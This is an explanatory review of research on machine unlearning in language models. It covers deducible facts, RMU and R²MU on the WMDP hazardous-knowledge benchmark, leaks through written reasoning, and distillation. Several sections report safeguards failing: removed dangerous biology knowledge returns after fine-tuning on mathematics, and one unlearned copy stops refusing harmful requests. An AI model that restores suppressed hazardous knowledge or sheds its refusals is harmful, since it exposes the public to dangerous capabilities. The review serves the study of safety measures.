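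To find a minimal set, the researchers wrote a program that starts from the target and lists every combination of facts that implies it. The program removes one fact at random from each combination that is still complete. Since that fact may follow from others, the program repeats the process for it, and continues until no complete combinations are left. Then it goes back through the removed facts and restores any that it can without making the target deducible. Different random choices give different minimal sets. To keep the fact about Camila from being deduced, for instance, the model could forget who her husband is or who Wyatt's father is. For more than half of the facts in the researchers' test, the program found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

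The researchers score an unlearning method against whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Recall is the share of that set the model has lost, and accuracy is the share of all other facts it still knows. A method that removed three of the four facts in one minimal set and one of the five in another would have a recall of 0.75. Finding the closest match can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case, so they use the closest match among the sets their program finds.

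Their test contains 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships across four generations and 300 biographical facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. There are 48 rules, such as the one about husbands and fathers. The researchers taught all the facts to four language models and then tried to unlearn 55 family relationships, one at a time. They used four methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the target.
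- Negative preference optimization does this more gently.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model harder on the target and subtracts the resulting change in the weights.
- Who's Harry Potter trains a similar copy and lowers the probability of words that the copy favours.

The table gives the average accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
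|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even in the best case, the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts in order to remove one. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much damage, but deep unlearning of a single fact can require removing more than ten. Losses were greatest among the facts closest to the target. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

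The threshold of 0.8 is also generous. A method with a recall of 0.8 has removed most of the facts it needed to, but at any recall below 1, no minimal set has been completely removed, so the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts.

The two larger models did better with every method except Who's Harry Potter, which seems to count against the claim that removal gets harder as models become more capable. The researchers suggest that larger models have a better grasp of how facts are related, so unlearning one fact also weakens related ones. But the evaluation program, not the models, applied the 48 rules, so the results show which premises a model had kept but not whether it could combine them.

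### Cutting the paths to a fact

All four of those models had 8 billion weights or fewer, and by 2026 they were long out of date. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, which have about 27 and 31 billion weights. The earlier test trained each model to forget only the target fact, then checked what else it had forgotten. Wang and colleagues first looked for the supporting facts and added some of them to the forget set.

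Their method first prompts the model for facts about the subject of the target fact, then about each person or thing in its answer, and so on until a path of facts connects the subject to the target fact's object. The answers may omit things the model associates with a name, so the method also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out words that the intermediate layers encode but the answer leaves out. On Gemma, adding the lens raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376. A second AI model judges whether the facts on each path support the target, and the method discards any path containing a fact that the first model doesn't reliably recall.

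The last step is a minimum cut. Each fact has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and the method removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path it has found. But confidence is a poor measure of usefulness. In the example of geometry and the three observations, suppose the model is 95 per cent confident of each. Geometry would have a weight of 0.95 and the observations a total weight of 2.85, so the method would remove geometry to make the model forget the Earth's shape. Wang and colleagues work with family ties and similar relationships, where no single fact has so many other uses.

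They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, choosing those with the most supporting paths, and compared three forget sets. One contained only the targets, another added the facts in the minimum cut, and the largest added every supporting fact that the search had found. These are the results with gradient ascent:

| Model | Forget set | Number of facts | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
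|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| | Targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | With minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| | With all supporting facts | 616 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| | Targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | With minimum cut | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| | With all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

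A forgetting score of 1 means every path contains at least one fact the model gets wrong, and lower confidence in a path earns partial credit. Gemma got a perfect score after unlearning all the supporting facts, but only because it had collapsed. It no longer gave its old answer to any question about nearby facts, and its reasoning score fell to zero. When it unlearned only the minimum cut, it kept most of its abilities and still forgot more than when the researchers targeted the 100 facts alone.

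On Qwen, more than half of the apparent gain from the cut came from having more examples in the forget set. The minimum cut more than doubles the size of that set, which means more training. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to the same size, 236 examples, its forgetting score rose from 0.799 to 0.871. The larger targets-only set also did less damage than the cut, leaving 0.857 of the nearby answers unchanged compared with 0.745.

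The search also misses paths. It found at least one for 93 per cent of the targets on Gemma and 96 per cent on Qwen, but a target can have others. Using a map of 4,122 relationships drawn from the novels, the researchers identified 2,794 usable paths on Gemma, about twice as many as the search found. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues think that poorer coverage of the extra targets may explain part of this. The seven novels are finished, so nobody will discover a new fact about the Weasleys that opens another path, but people measure shadows and publish flight times every day, and that new evidence could open more paths to a real scientific fact.

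### Where language models don't fit the logic

Deep unlearning holds the rules fixed and removes only facts. If geometry is one of the rules, it has to stay, and removing facts fails when a new observation arrives. The definition considers only what follows from the facts the model has kept, so a model could satisfy it and then deduce the target from a document that a user uploads.

Models also don't need a strict rule to reach an answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The model can't validly deduce that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites make craters too, but that would be a good guess. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) identifies such cases by retraining a model without a particular Wikipedia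 article. Some facts appear in no other article, yet the retrained model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. The researchers call these "inferred facts" because they assume the model gets them from general knowledge or from the most similar remaining article. A list of 48 rules about families wouldn't catch inferences like these.

In another respect, the logic is too strict. AGM assumes a reasoner that sees every consequence of its beliefs, however remote. The philosopher Isaac Levi took this to describe what people are committed to believing, which is far more than they actually believe. Hase describes unlearning as belief revision for a reasoner with limited powers. For such a reasoner, some deductions are too long to matter, and blocking them would do damage for no benefit. Wang and colleagues already limit the length of the paths they search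 for. But the limit would have to rise as models became able to follow longer chains of reasoning, and the number of facts to remove would probably rise with it.

Contradictions are a more basic difficulty. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner that believed both that the Earth is round and that it isn't would be committed to every sentence. Belief bases handle contradictions better because they can contain one without containing every other sentence. Language models contradict themselves, and Hase and colleagues doubt that a model always has a single set of beliefs to revise. A model trained on the writing of many authors may imitate whichever author suits the context. Unlearning might then change its answers to a geography pupil but not to an airline pilot. Training on a fixed body of text also gives a model no practice in revising its beliefs, so there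 is little reason to expect a few more training steps to revise them rationally.

It can also be hard to say what a rational revision would be. If the Earth isn't round, it could be a disc, a cube or an endless plain. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that the moon is made of cheese. It is unclear whether the model should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Nobody has a list of correct answers to check the model's conclusions against.

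To get such a list, Hase and colleagues generated artificial text stating 100,000 facts, based on the Wikidata database, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million weights on this text and fitted an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same data. Then they edited single facts in the language model and compared its new probabilities with those of the ideal reasoner.

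One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The ideal reasoner switched her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model didn't. It didn't even accept the statement that the new fact "is true". Across all the edits that should have changed a related answer, the model learned the edited fact every time but got the related answer right only 1 per cent of the time. The model was incoherent even before the edits. Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation should have added up to 1, but they were off by about 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after.

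Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, but the result suggests that changing one belief can leave nearly all connected beliefs unchanged. For the Earth's shape, those would include the premises from which a better reasoner could deduce the shape again.

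## What else does a model lose when a fact or a subject is unlearned?

Hase and colleagues' edits changed too little in the model, but unlearning methods often change too much. They can remove general knowledge or mathematical skill, and may still fail to remove the targeted fact or subject.

### Lowering the probability of an answer

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Used alone, it can destroy much of a model's general ability along with the targeted facts. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to about 40,000 Wikipedia facts that GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, could reproduce. Afterwards GPT-J reproduced none of them, but its average score on three general tests had fallen from 0.656 to 0.167. The tests measure how well a model can predict the last word of a passage, identify the most likely continuation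 of an everyday scene, and answer easy science questions.

The usual remedy is to add a retain loss, a method that Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call gradient difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, but the forget loss still has no lower limit. Wang, Wu and colleagues limit the damage more directly by looking for the weight change that most disturbs a few layers' response to the target facts while keeping its effect on ordinary text below a fixed bound. This kept GPT-J's general score at 0.639, though the model could still state 14 per cent of the facts. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, with a different set of facts, loosening the bound cut the share of surviving facts from 13 to 7 per cent and lowered the general score from 0.49 to 0.46.

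Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss so that it levels off. If p₀ is the probability that the model gave to the original answer before unlearning, and p is the probability it gives now, then

NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where the engineer chooses β. With β = 1, cutting the probability of "round" from 0.9 to 0.01 lowers this loss from 1.39 to 0.02. A further cut to 0.0001 can lower it by only another 0.02, whereas with gradient ascent the second cut would lower the loss as much as the first. The pressure on the weights therefore fades once the model has stopped giving the answer.

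Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular strings of words, so a new wording can still elicit the fact, as it did with the civil engineer in TOFU.

### Scrambling the internal signals

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the middle of the network instead of on its answers. It appeared in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. RMU has two losses:

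forget loss = ‖M(x) − c·u‖², averaged over texts x in the forget set

retain loss = ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², averaged over texts x in the retain set

M(x) is the list of numbers that one chosen layer outputs for a text x, and M₀(x) is the list it output before unlearning. The vector u points in a random direction, and c sets its length. Training on the forget loss moves the layer's output for dangerous texts towards this meaningless vector, so the later layers receive no useful information. Once the output matches the vector, the forget loss is zero and stops changing the output. The retain loss penalises any change in the layer's output for ordinary texts.

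Both losses can reach their minimum without the model erasing anything, because the network can scramble the signal while the knowledge stays in the weights of other layers.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights. Its score on the WMDP questions fell from 75.7 to 30.6 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 73.4 to 68.2 per cent. The MMLU score of a version with 8 billion weights fell from 53 to 46 per cent.

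These averages are a poor measure of losses in the subjects nearest to the target. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if a model's virology score fell from 80 per cent to 25 and nothing else changed, its average would drop by only about one point. A developer who removes dangerous virology would need a separate score for the ordinary virology that doctors use. In the deep unlearning experiment, losses were greatest among the family facts closest to the target, which gives reason to expect larger losses in ordinary virology than in more distant subjects.

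### When the model writes out its reasoning

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out can contain knowledge that its final answer leaves out. Wang, Fan and colleagues had another AI model read the reasoning that their unlearned models wrote for each WMDP question. They counted the reasoning as a leak if it supplied relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. The table gives percentages, and the reasoning score is the average of three difficult tests of mathematics and science.

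| Model | Method | Reasoning that leaks | WMDP answers right | Reasoning score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | None | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| | RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 46.0 |
| | R²MU without mathematics data | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| | R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 46.4 |
| 14 billion weights | None | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| | RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
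| | R²MU without mathematics data | 0.8 | 31.0 | 16.9 | 68.2 |
| | R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 | 68.4 |

After RMU, the larger model rarely chose the right answer, but almost a third of its reasoning still leaked. Its reasoning score also fell by 17 points, compared with 3 for the smaller model. NPO reduced the larger model's scores to zero on all three tests, even though the NPO loss levels off. Forcing the models to begin with an empty block of reasoning hardly reduced the leaks.

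R²MU, Wang, Fan and colleagues' method, also scrambles the signals for the written reasoning. Scrambling alone stopped nearly all the leaks but destroyed the smaller model's mathematics. They then added a set of worked mathematics problems and penalised any change in the model's signals on them, which restored most of the lost reasoning. MMLU scores stayed the same as under RMU. The added data seems to have protected the kind of reasoning it contained and little else. A developer who wanted to keep astronomy and spectroscopy might need worked examples from those fields too, and good astronomy examples would be full of evidence that the Earth is round.

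Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found that R²MU can also make a model's answers incoherent, which multiple-choice questions can easily miss. They taught an 8-billion-weight reasoning model about the invented authors in TOFU, used R²MU to remove what it had learned about some of them, and then asked open questions about those authors. The model's output was incoherent on at least 95 per cent of the questions. Its score on what it should have kept (the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge) fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

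Gradient ascent kept that score at 0.757 or higher, but mainly because it removed little. More than 60 per cent of the model's answers still leaked facts about the authors. When the model had to unlearn larger groups of authors, over 90 per cent of the answers that didn't leak contained invented details, so a user couldn't easily tell that the model had lost something.

Maccoby and Wang avoid both problems by leaving the weights alone. A small detector checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system discards the rest of the reasoning and inserts a trained signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. In their tests no answer leaked, and the score on retained knowledge stayed within 0.016 of the original. But the model still has all the knowledge, so anyone who runs it without the detector can retrieve it.

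A scientific deduction would also be harder for the detector to catch than facts about an invented author. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that it may miss a leak spread over several sentences. In a derivation of the Earth's shape, for example, one sentence gives the angle of a shadow and another gives the distance between two cities, and neither would look like a leak until the model combined them.

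Other tests from 2026 also found unlearned facts in models' reasoning after they had disappeared from the answers. *ShadowBench* (2026) found that reasoning models rebuilt a forbidden identity in their written steps in over 74 per cent of cases when the target was well known. When the target was obscure, the name stayed hidden, but the models still answered 60 to 90 per cent of indirect questions correctly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested three models and six algorithms, and found that removed facts could leak through multi-step questions. *CiPO* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method for reasoning models, scores each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1 and gives a full reconstruction of the fact the same score as plain recall. That score suits a developer who only wants the fact to stay hidden, but it doesn't distinguish between remembering the fact and working it out again.

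### Removing one scientific claim

Scientific claims are less self-contained than the biographies in TOFU, each of which covers one person. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests whether a model can unlearn such a claim. It contains 438 claims from 245 papers, some in computer science, some in medicine and some that journals have retracted. All the papers come from a public text collection used to train the OLMo models, so OLMo had probably been trained on them.

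For each claim, the researchers generated up to eight questions in four formats, including multiple choice and true or false. They divided the questions into two sets, trained the model to forget the answers in the first set, and tested it on both. A model that had lost the claim should do badly on both sets. They also tested the model on other details from the same papers and on claims from papers that those papers cite.

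The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning in four of their experiments. Both methods also trained on a retain set.

| Model, papers and method | First set | Second set | Same papers, other details | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 83 → 72 | 91 → 84 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, retracted, gradient difference | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 88 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 59 → 59 |
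| Llama 3, retracted, NPO | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 93 → 80 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |
| Llama 3, medicine, NPO | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 83 → 94 | 63 → 70 | 65 → 47 |

In the first experiment, OLMo lost 36 points on the questions used for unlearning but only one point on other questions about the same claims. It lost 11 points on details from the same papers that it was supposed to keep. On questions not used for unlearning, the model therefore lost more neighbouring knowledge than knowledge of the claims themselves.

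Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly limited to the questions used to produce it. Llama 3 with NPO is an exception, because its scores on the second set of questions also fell sharply. Its MMLU score fell too, by 14 points in one of these experiments and 17 in the other. In the medical experiment, Llama's scores on the neighbouring knowledge went up, probably because the retain set used in NPO training included that knowledge. An engineer who checked only those scores would have thought the unlearning had done no damage.

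The scores of 13 and 15 per cent on the second set are also suspicious because a model that didn't know the claim should score higher by guessing, since every question has only a few possible answers. Llama may have been avoiding the right answers, which would require it to retain some trace of them, or it may have failed to give a usable answer at all.

A claim should be harder to remove than a document. An engineer can check whether a model still reproduces a document's fixed sequence of words, but a claim can be worded in any number of ways, and other papers may repeat it or report evidence for it. Some claims also follow from general knowledge. One claim in SciUnlearn is that a multilingual program that ranks the skills needed for a job got better in English and worse in other languages after further training on English job titles. A model never trained on the paper might well predict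 this result.

Paul and colleagues tested whether OLMo was remembering the claims or reasoning its way to them. OLMo gave much higher probabilities to answers from its training papers than to answers from papers published later, which suggests memory. They accept that this can't rule out reasoning in every case. A version of the work listed for ICML 2026, *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?*, describes claims as "fundamentally more challenging" to unlearn than ordinary facts. That is plausible, but SciUnlearn contains no ordinary facts for comparison.

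### The order of earlier training

The damage also depends on how the model learned what it knows. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that a local method, which computes its changes from the forget set alone, can't always reproduce the behaviour of a model retrained without that set.

The proof uses a simple linear model with more weights than it needs to fit its data. Suppose that two copies train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Call the difference D₀. If both copies then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference after t steps is

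D(t) = (I + M)ᵗ × D₀, where M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

Here I is the identity matrix, X holds the k examples in the forget set, and η is the size of each step. Along any direction that the forget examples affect, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1. If that number is 1.1, the difference grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The two copies' predictions also move apart, so eventually they can't both be close to a single retrained model's predictions.

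Gradient ascent might ruin any model if it runs for long enough, and stopping early might prevent this. Yu and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in real language models after only a little unlearning. They took five models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and trained each in four stages: following instructions, learning about TOFU's invented authors, solving school mathematics problems and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, which differed only in when the refusal stage came, and then unlearned the refusals. The effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between some versions of the same model. Models were usually slowest to unlearn the refusals if they had learned them last.

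Training order also affected how deep the forgetting went. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same kind of answer and then unlearned one of them. The other wording also became unlikely with two of the six training orders, but survived with the other four. The same algorithm can therefore produce deeper forgetting in one model than in another trained on the same data in a different order.

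The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, such as gradient difference and RMU, although those methods need retained data that represents everything worth keeping. Retraining can also give different results depending on the order of its stages, so the same retrained model isn't obviously the right target for both copies. Still, an outside developer who downloads a model seldom knows the order of its training stages, and can't use the algorithm and the forget set alone to predict the damage.

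### Knowledge that comes back

Much of the knowledge that unlearning seems to remove is still in the weights. In 2024, Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Since the training didn't contain the facts being tested, the models must have kept most of them.

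Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training. Tests based on TOFU teach models about invented authors in this way, which is another reason why success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a model can unlearn the Earth's shape.

Even training on an unrelated subject can bring back unlearned knowledge. A 2026 experiment used six copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn dangerous biology by a different method. Further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the WMDP biology score for five of the six methods. The copy unlearned with RMU rose from 28 to almost 70 per cent, close to the original model's 73, while its MMLU score fell slightly. A company that adapted such a model to teach arithmetic could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

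The results for the other copies are harder to interpret. Gradient difference had reduced one copy to guessing on MMLU. The mathematics training raised its MMLU and biology scores by almost 30 points each, so it may have recovered its general ability to answer questions. The score also rose for a sixth method, which combined NPO with another technique, but the model was writing nonsense and the experimenter didn't count this as recovery. That copy had scored about 55 per cent on MMLU before the mathematics training, so a model can evidently do fairly well on multiple-choice questions when it can't write a coherent paragraph.

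Unlearning also changed behaviour unrelated to biology. The original model refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests, while one of the unlearned copies refused none of them.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the knowledge is back. In a related test, the experimenter altered the internal signals of two copies unlearned with RMU or a variant of it, which raised their biology scores without any further training. In a sample of answers that had changed and were now correct, only 40 per cent from one copy and 47 per cent from the other came with an explanation that supported them. A smaller check after the mathematics training gave similar results. But even for questions that the copies had answered correctly throughout, between 30 and 37 per cent of the explanations contradicted the answer or made no sense, compared with about 7 per cent for the original model. The samples were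 small, but they suggest that unlearning had damaged the copies' ability to explain their answers to biology questions they could still answer correctly.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If the old weights keep the knowledge, one remedy is to start again with new weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with small models they had trained. They tried to remove Korean from a model trained on English and Korean, and to remove multiplication and division from an arithmetic model while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained models without the unwanted material.

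The researchers first trained the original models to imitate the clean ones until their outputs were almost identical, which is perfect unlearning by the usual standard. But when trained again on Korean or multiplication, the imitators learned it much faster than the clean models did. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same clean model took about as long to learn it as the clean model did. So a model can keep a hidden skill that comparing its answers with a clean model's would not reveal.

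In practice there is no clean model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues use an unlearned one as the teacher. They train a new network, the student, on ordinary text to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Developers already use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper models. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and doesn't copy its weights, it picks up little of what remains in those weights but no longer appears in the outputs.

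The drawback is the cost, because the student has to learn everything else from the beginning. Lee and colleagues reduce this by starting from damaged weights instead of entirely random ones:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α ranges from 0, which leaves the network unchanged, to 1, which erases it completely. A larger α makes the removed skill harder to bring back, but the student needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, the removed skill was as hard to restore in the students as in models retrained on filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as retraining. It saves much more on labelling, since someone has to mark only 0.01 per cent of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

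The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher produced by the best unlearning method got 80 per cent of additions and subtractions right and 1.3 per cent of multiplications and divisions. The RMU teacher scored 62 and 6.8 per cent, and its student was less resistant to relearning. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the full procedure made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little training, because they could distil on only a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train the original model.

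More compute might repair that loss, but the student could still re-derive the removed belief, because it would also learn whatever the teacher retained about trigonometry, noon shadows and flight times.

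## Are facts and reasoning stored separately in a language model?

Making a model forget the Earth's shape without harming its trigonometry would be easy if it stored the two in separate weights, but it might be possible even if they share weights. Unlearning changes many weights at once, so an engineer only needs to find a combination of small changes that makes the model worse at recalling the Earth's shape and doesn't affect its trigonometry.

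### The overlap between two gradients

Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on a fact, which lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases, and g_r the gradient of the loss on reasoning problems. Gradient ascent adds η × g_f to the weights, where η is a small number. If η is small enough to ignore terms in η², the two losses change by

change in fact loss ≈ η × ‖g_f‖²

change in reasoning loss ≈ η × ‖g_f‖ × ‖g_r‖ × cos φ

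Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine of φ measures their overlap, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, removing the fact improves the reasoning.

Suppose both gradients have length 2 and the step size η is 0.1. Each step then raises the fact loss by 0.4. It also raises the reasoning loss, by 0.04 if the cosine between the gradients is 0.1 and by 0.36 if it is 0.9. If the gradients stayed the same for ten steps, the fact loss would rise by 4, cutting the probability of "round" from 0.9 to below 0.02. The probability of a correct answer to a reasoning problem would fall from 0.9 to about 0.6 with a cosine of 0.1, and to about 0.02 with a cosine of 0.9. So even a cosine of 0.1 can noticeably harm reasoning.

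The engineer can do better by subtracting from g_f the part that points along g_r. The reasoning loss then doesn't change to first order, and each step raises the fact loss by 0.4 × (1 − cos² φ), which is 0.396 at the low overlap and 0.076 at the high one. A harmless direction therefore exists unless the two gradients are exactly parallel. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also point out that such a direction can exist in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. But a real model has thousands of skills with different gradients, and a step has to avoid harming any of them. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that a step that achieves enough forgetting on a hard enough problem can't avoid harming performance on the retained data.

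Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked the overlap at every step while Llama-2-7B unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors by gradient ascent. The model got worse on other data at nearly the same time, and by nearly the same amount, as it forgot the authors. Gradient ascent itself caused some of this harm. If p is the probability the model gives a word, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. As p falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the multiplier therefore grows from about 1 to 100, and a slight overlap does more and more harm. When the researchers weighted each word by its remaining probability, the harm became much smaller than the forgetting. Harm to other data therefore doesn't always mean that a model stores two things together.

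Overlap may also explain why the facts closest to the target were damaged most in the deep unlearning test. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, in a simple linear model, forgetting an example mostly damages other examples that the model represents similarly. *GONE* (2026) found the same pattern in language models, but the effect was modest, with a gap of 10 per cent in answer probability between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones.

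*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. The researchers trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, with a method that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. Under two unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of biology forgotten. Under a third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, which was within the margin of error. The training method may have changed more than the separation. The experiment also doesn't show how far facts are separate from reasoning, because biology and history are both bodies of fact.

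### Fifteen facts in a small model

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, claim that they are separate enough for a model to forget facts without harming its reasoning, and perhaps to reason better as a result. They assume that the cosine between the gradients for factual recall and for logical reasoning is never larger than a small number δ, whatever its sign. They then prove that one step changes the reasoning loss by at most

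η × δ × ‖g_f‖ × ‖g_r‖, plus terms of order η²

This is the formula for the reasoning loss with δ in place of the cosine. The step in the proof lowers the loss on the facts, but the bound limits the size of the change, so it also applies to a step that raises that loss. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the bound covers only one step, while a model takes many steps to unlearn something.

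Peng and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.11 ± 0.07 between recalling which country a city is in and answering questions from a supplied passage. Answering questions from a passage is very different from doing trigonometry, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure the overlap with mathematics.

They tested their method on 15 such facts in a model with half a billion weights. After the unlearning, the model couldn't recall any of the facts unaided, but it answered every question when a passage contained the answer. A simple classifier could identify the fact from the signals in one layer 93.3 per cent of the time before the unlearning and 6.7 per cent afterwards, which is chance for 15 facts. The fact might still be present in other layers or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

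The evidence on reasoning is much weaker. Peng and colleagues show the modified model's work on two school mathematics problems, which it now divides into numbered steps, but they report no score. The original model had already solved both problems and shown its working. The experiment supports the claim that a small model can lose a few isolated facts and still use a text it is given, but it provides little evidence on whether the model can still calculate.

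### Sorting weights by how widely the model uses them

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of AI models, used a larger model and tested it on many more tasks. They sorted directions in the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If the model uses a direction for many kinds of text, moving the weights along it worsens predictions across those texts, so the average curvature is high. A direction used for only one memorised passage may be vital to that passage, but its curvature is close to zero when averaged over millions of words of other text.

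The researchers ran about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) through OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. For each matrix of weights W that they edited, they recorded the signals going in and the gradients at the output. From these they calculated a set of input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and a set of output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. They could then write the matrix as a sum of pieces:

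W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The product λᵢμⱼ approximates the curvature of each piece. The researchers ranked the pieces by this product, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three late layers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
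| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Physics, multiple choice | 23.6 | 19.9 |
| Chemistry, multiple choice | 16.3 | 12.0 |

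The edit preserved logic and almost eliminated recitation, but the split was not clean, because arithmetic got worse by more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. A model damaged in this way might follow Eratosthenes's method correctly and still get the Earth's circumference wrong. Scores in physics and chemistry, the subjects in the table closest to astronomy and spectroscopy, also fell, although the original model was poor at both.

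Merullo and colleagues can't say why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised sums as children memorise times tables, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it rarely needs for its training text. Other studies support the second explanation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons that work out different digits of an answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that sums in symbols, computer code and word problems share a core of roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer. If these studies are right, low curvature is a sign that the model rarely uses something, whether or not it memorised it. An engineer might then protect arithmetic by measuring curvature on text that contains more of it, though Merullo and colleagues didn't test this. Their Goodfire paper, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, also leaves open how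 more advanced mathematics would fare in a more capable model.

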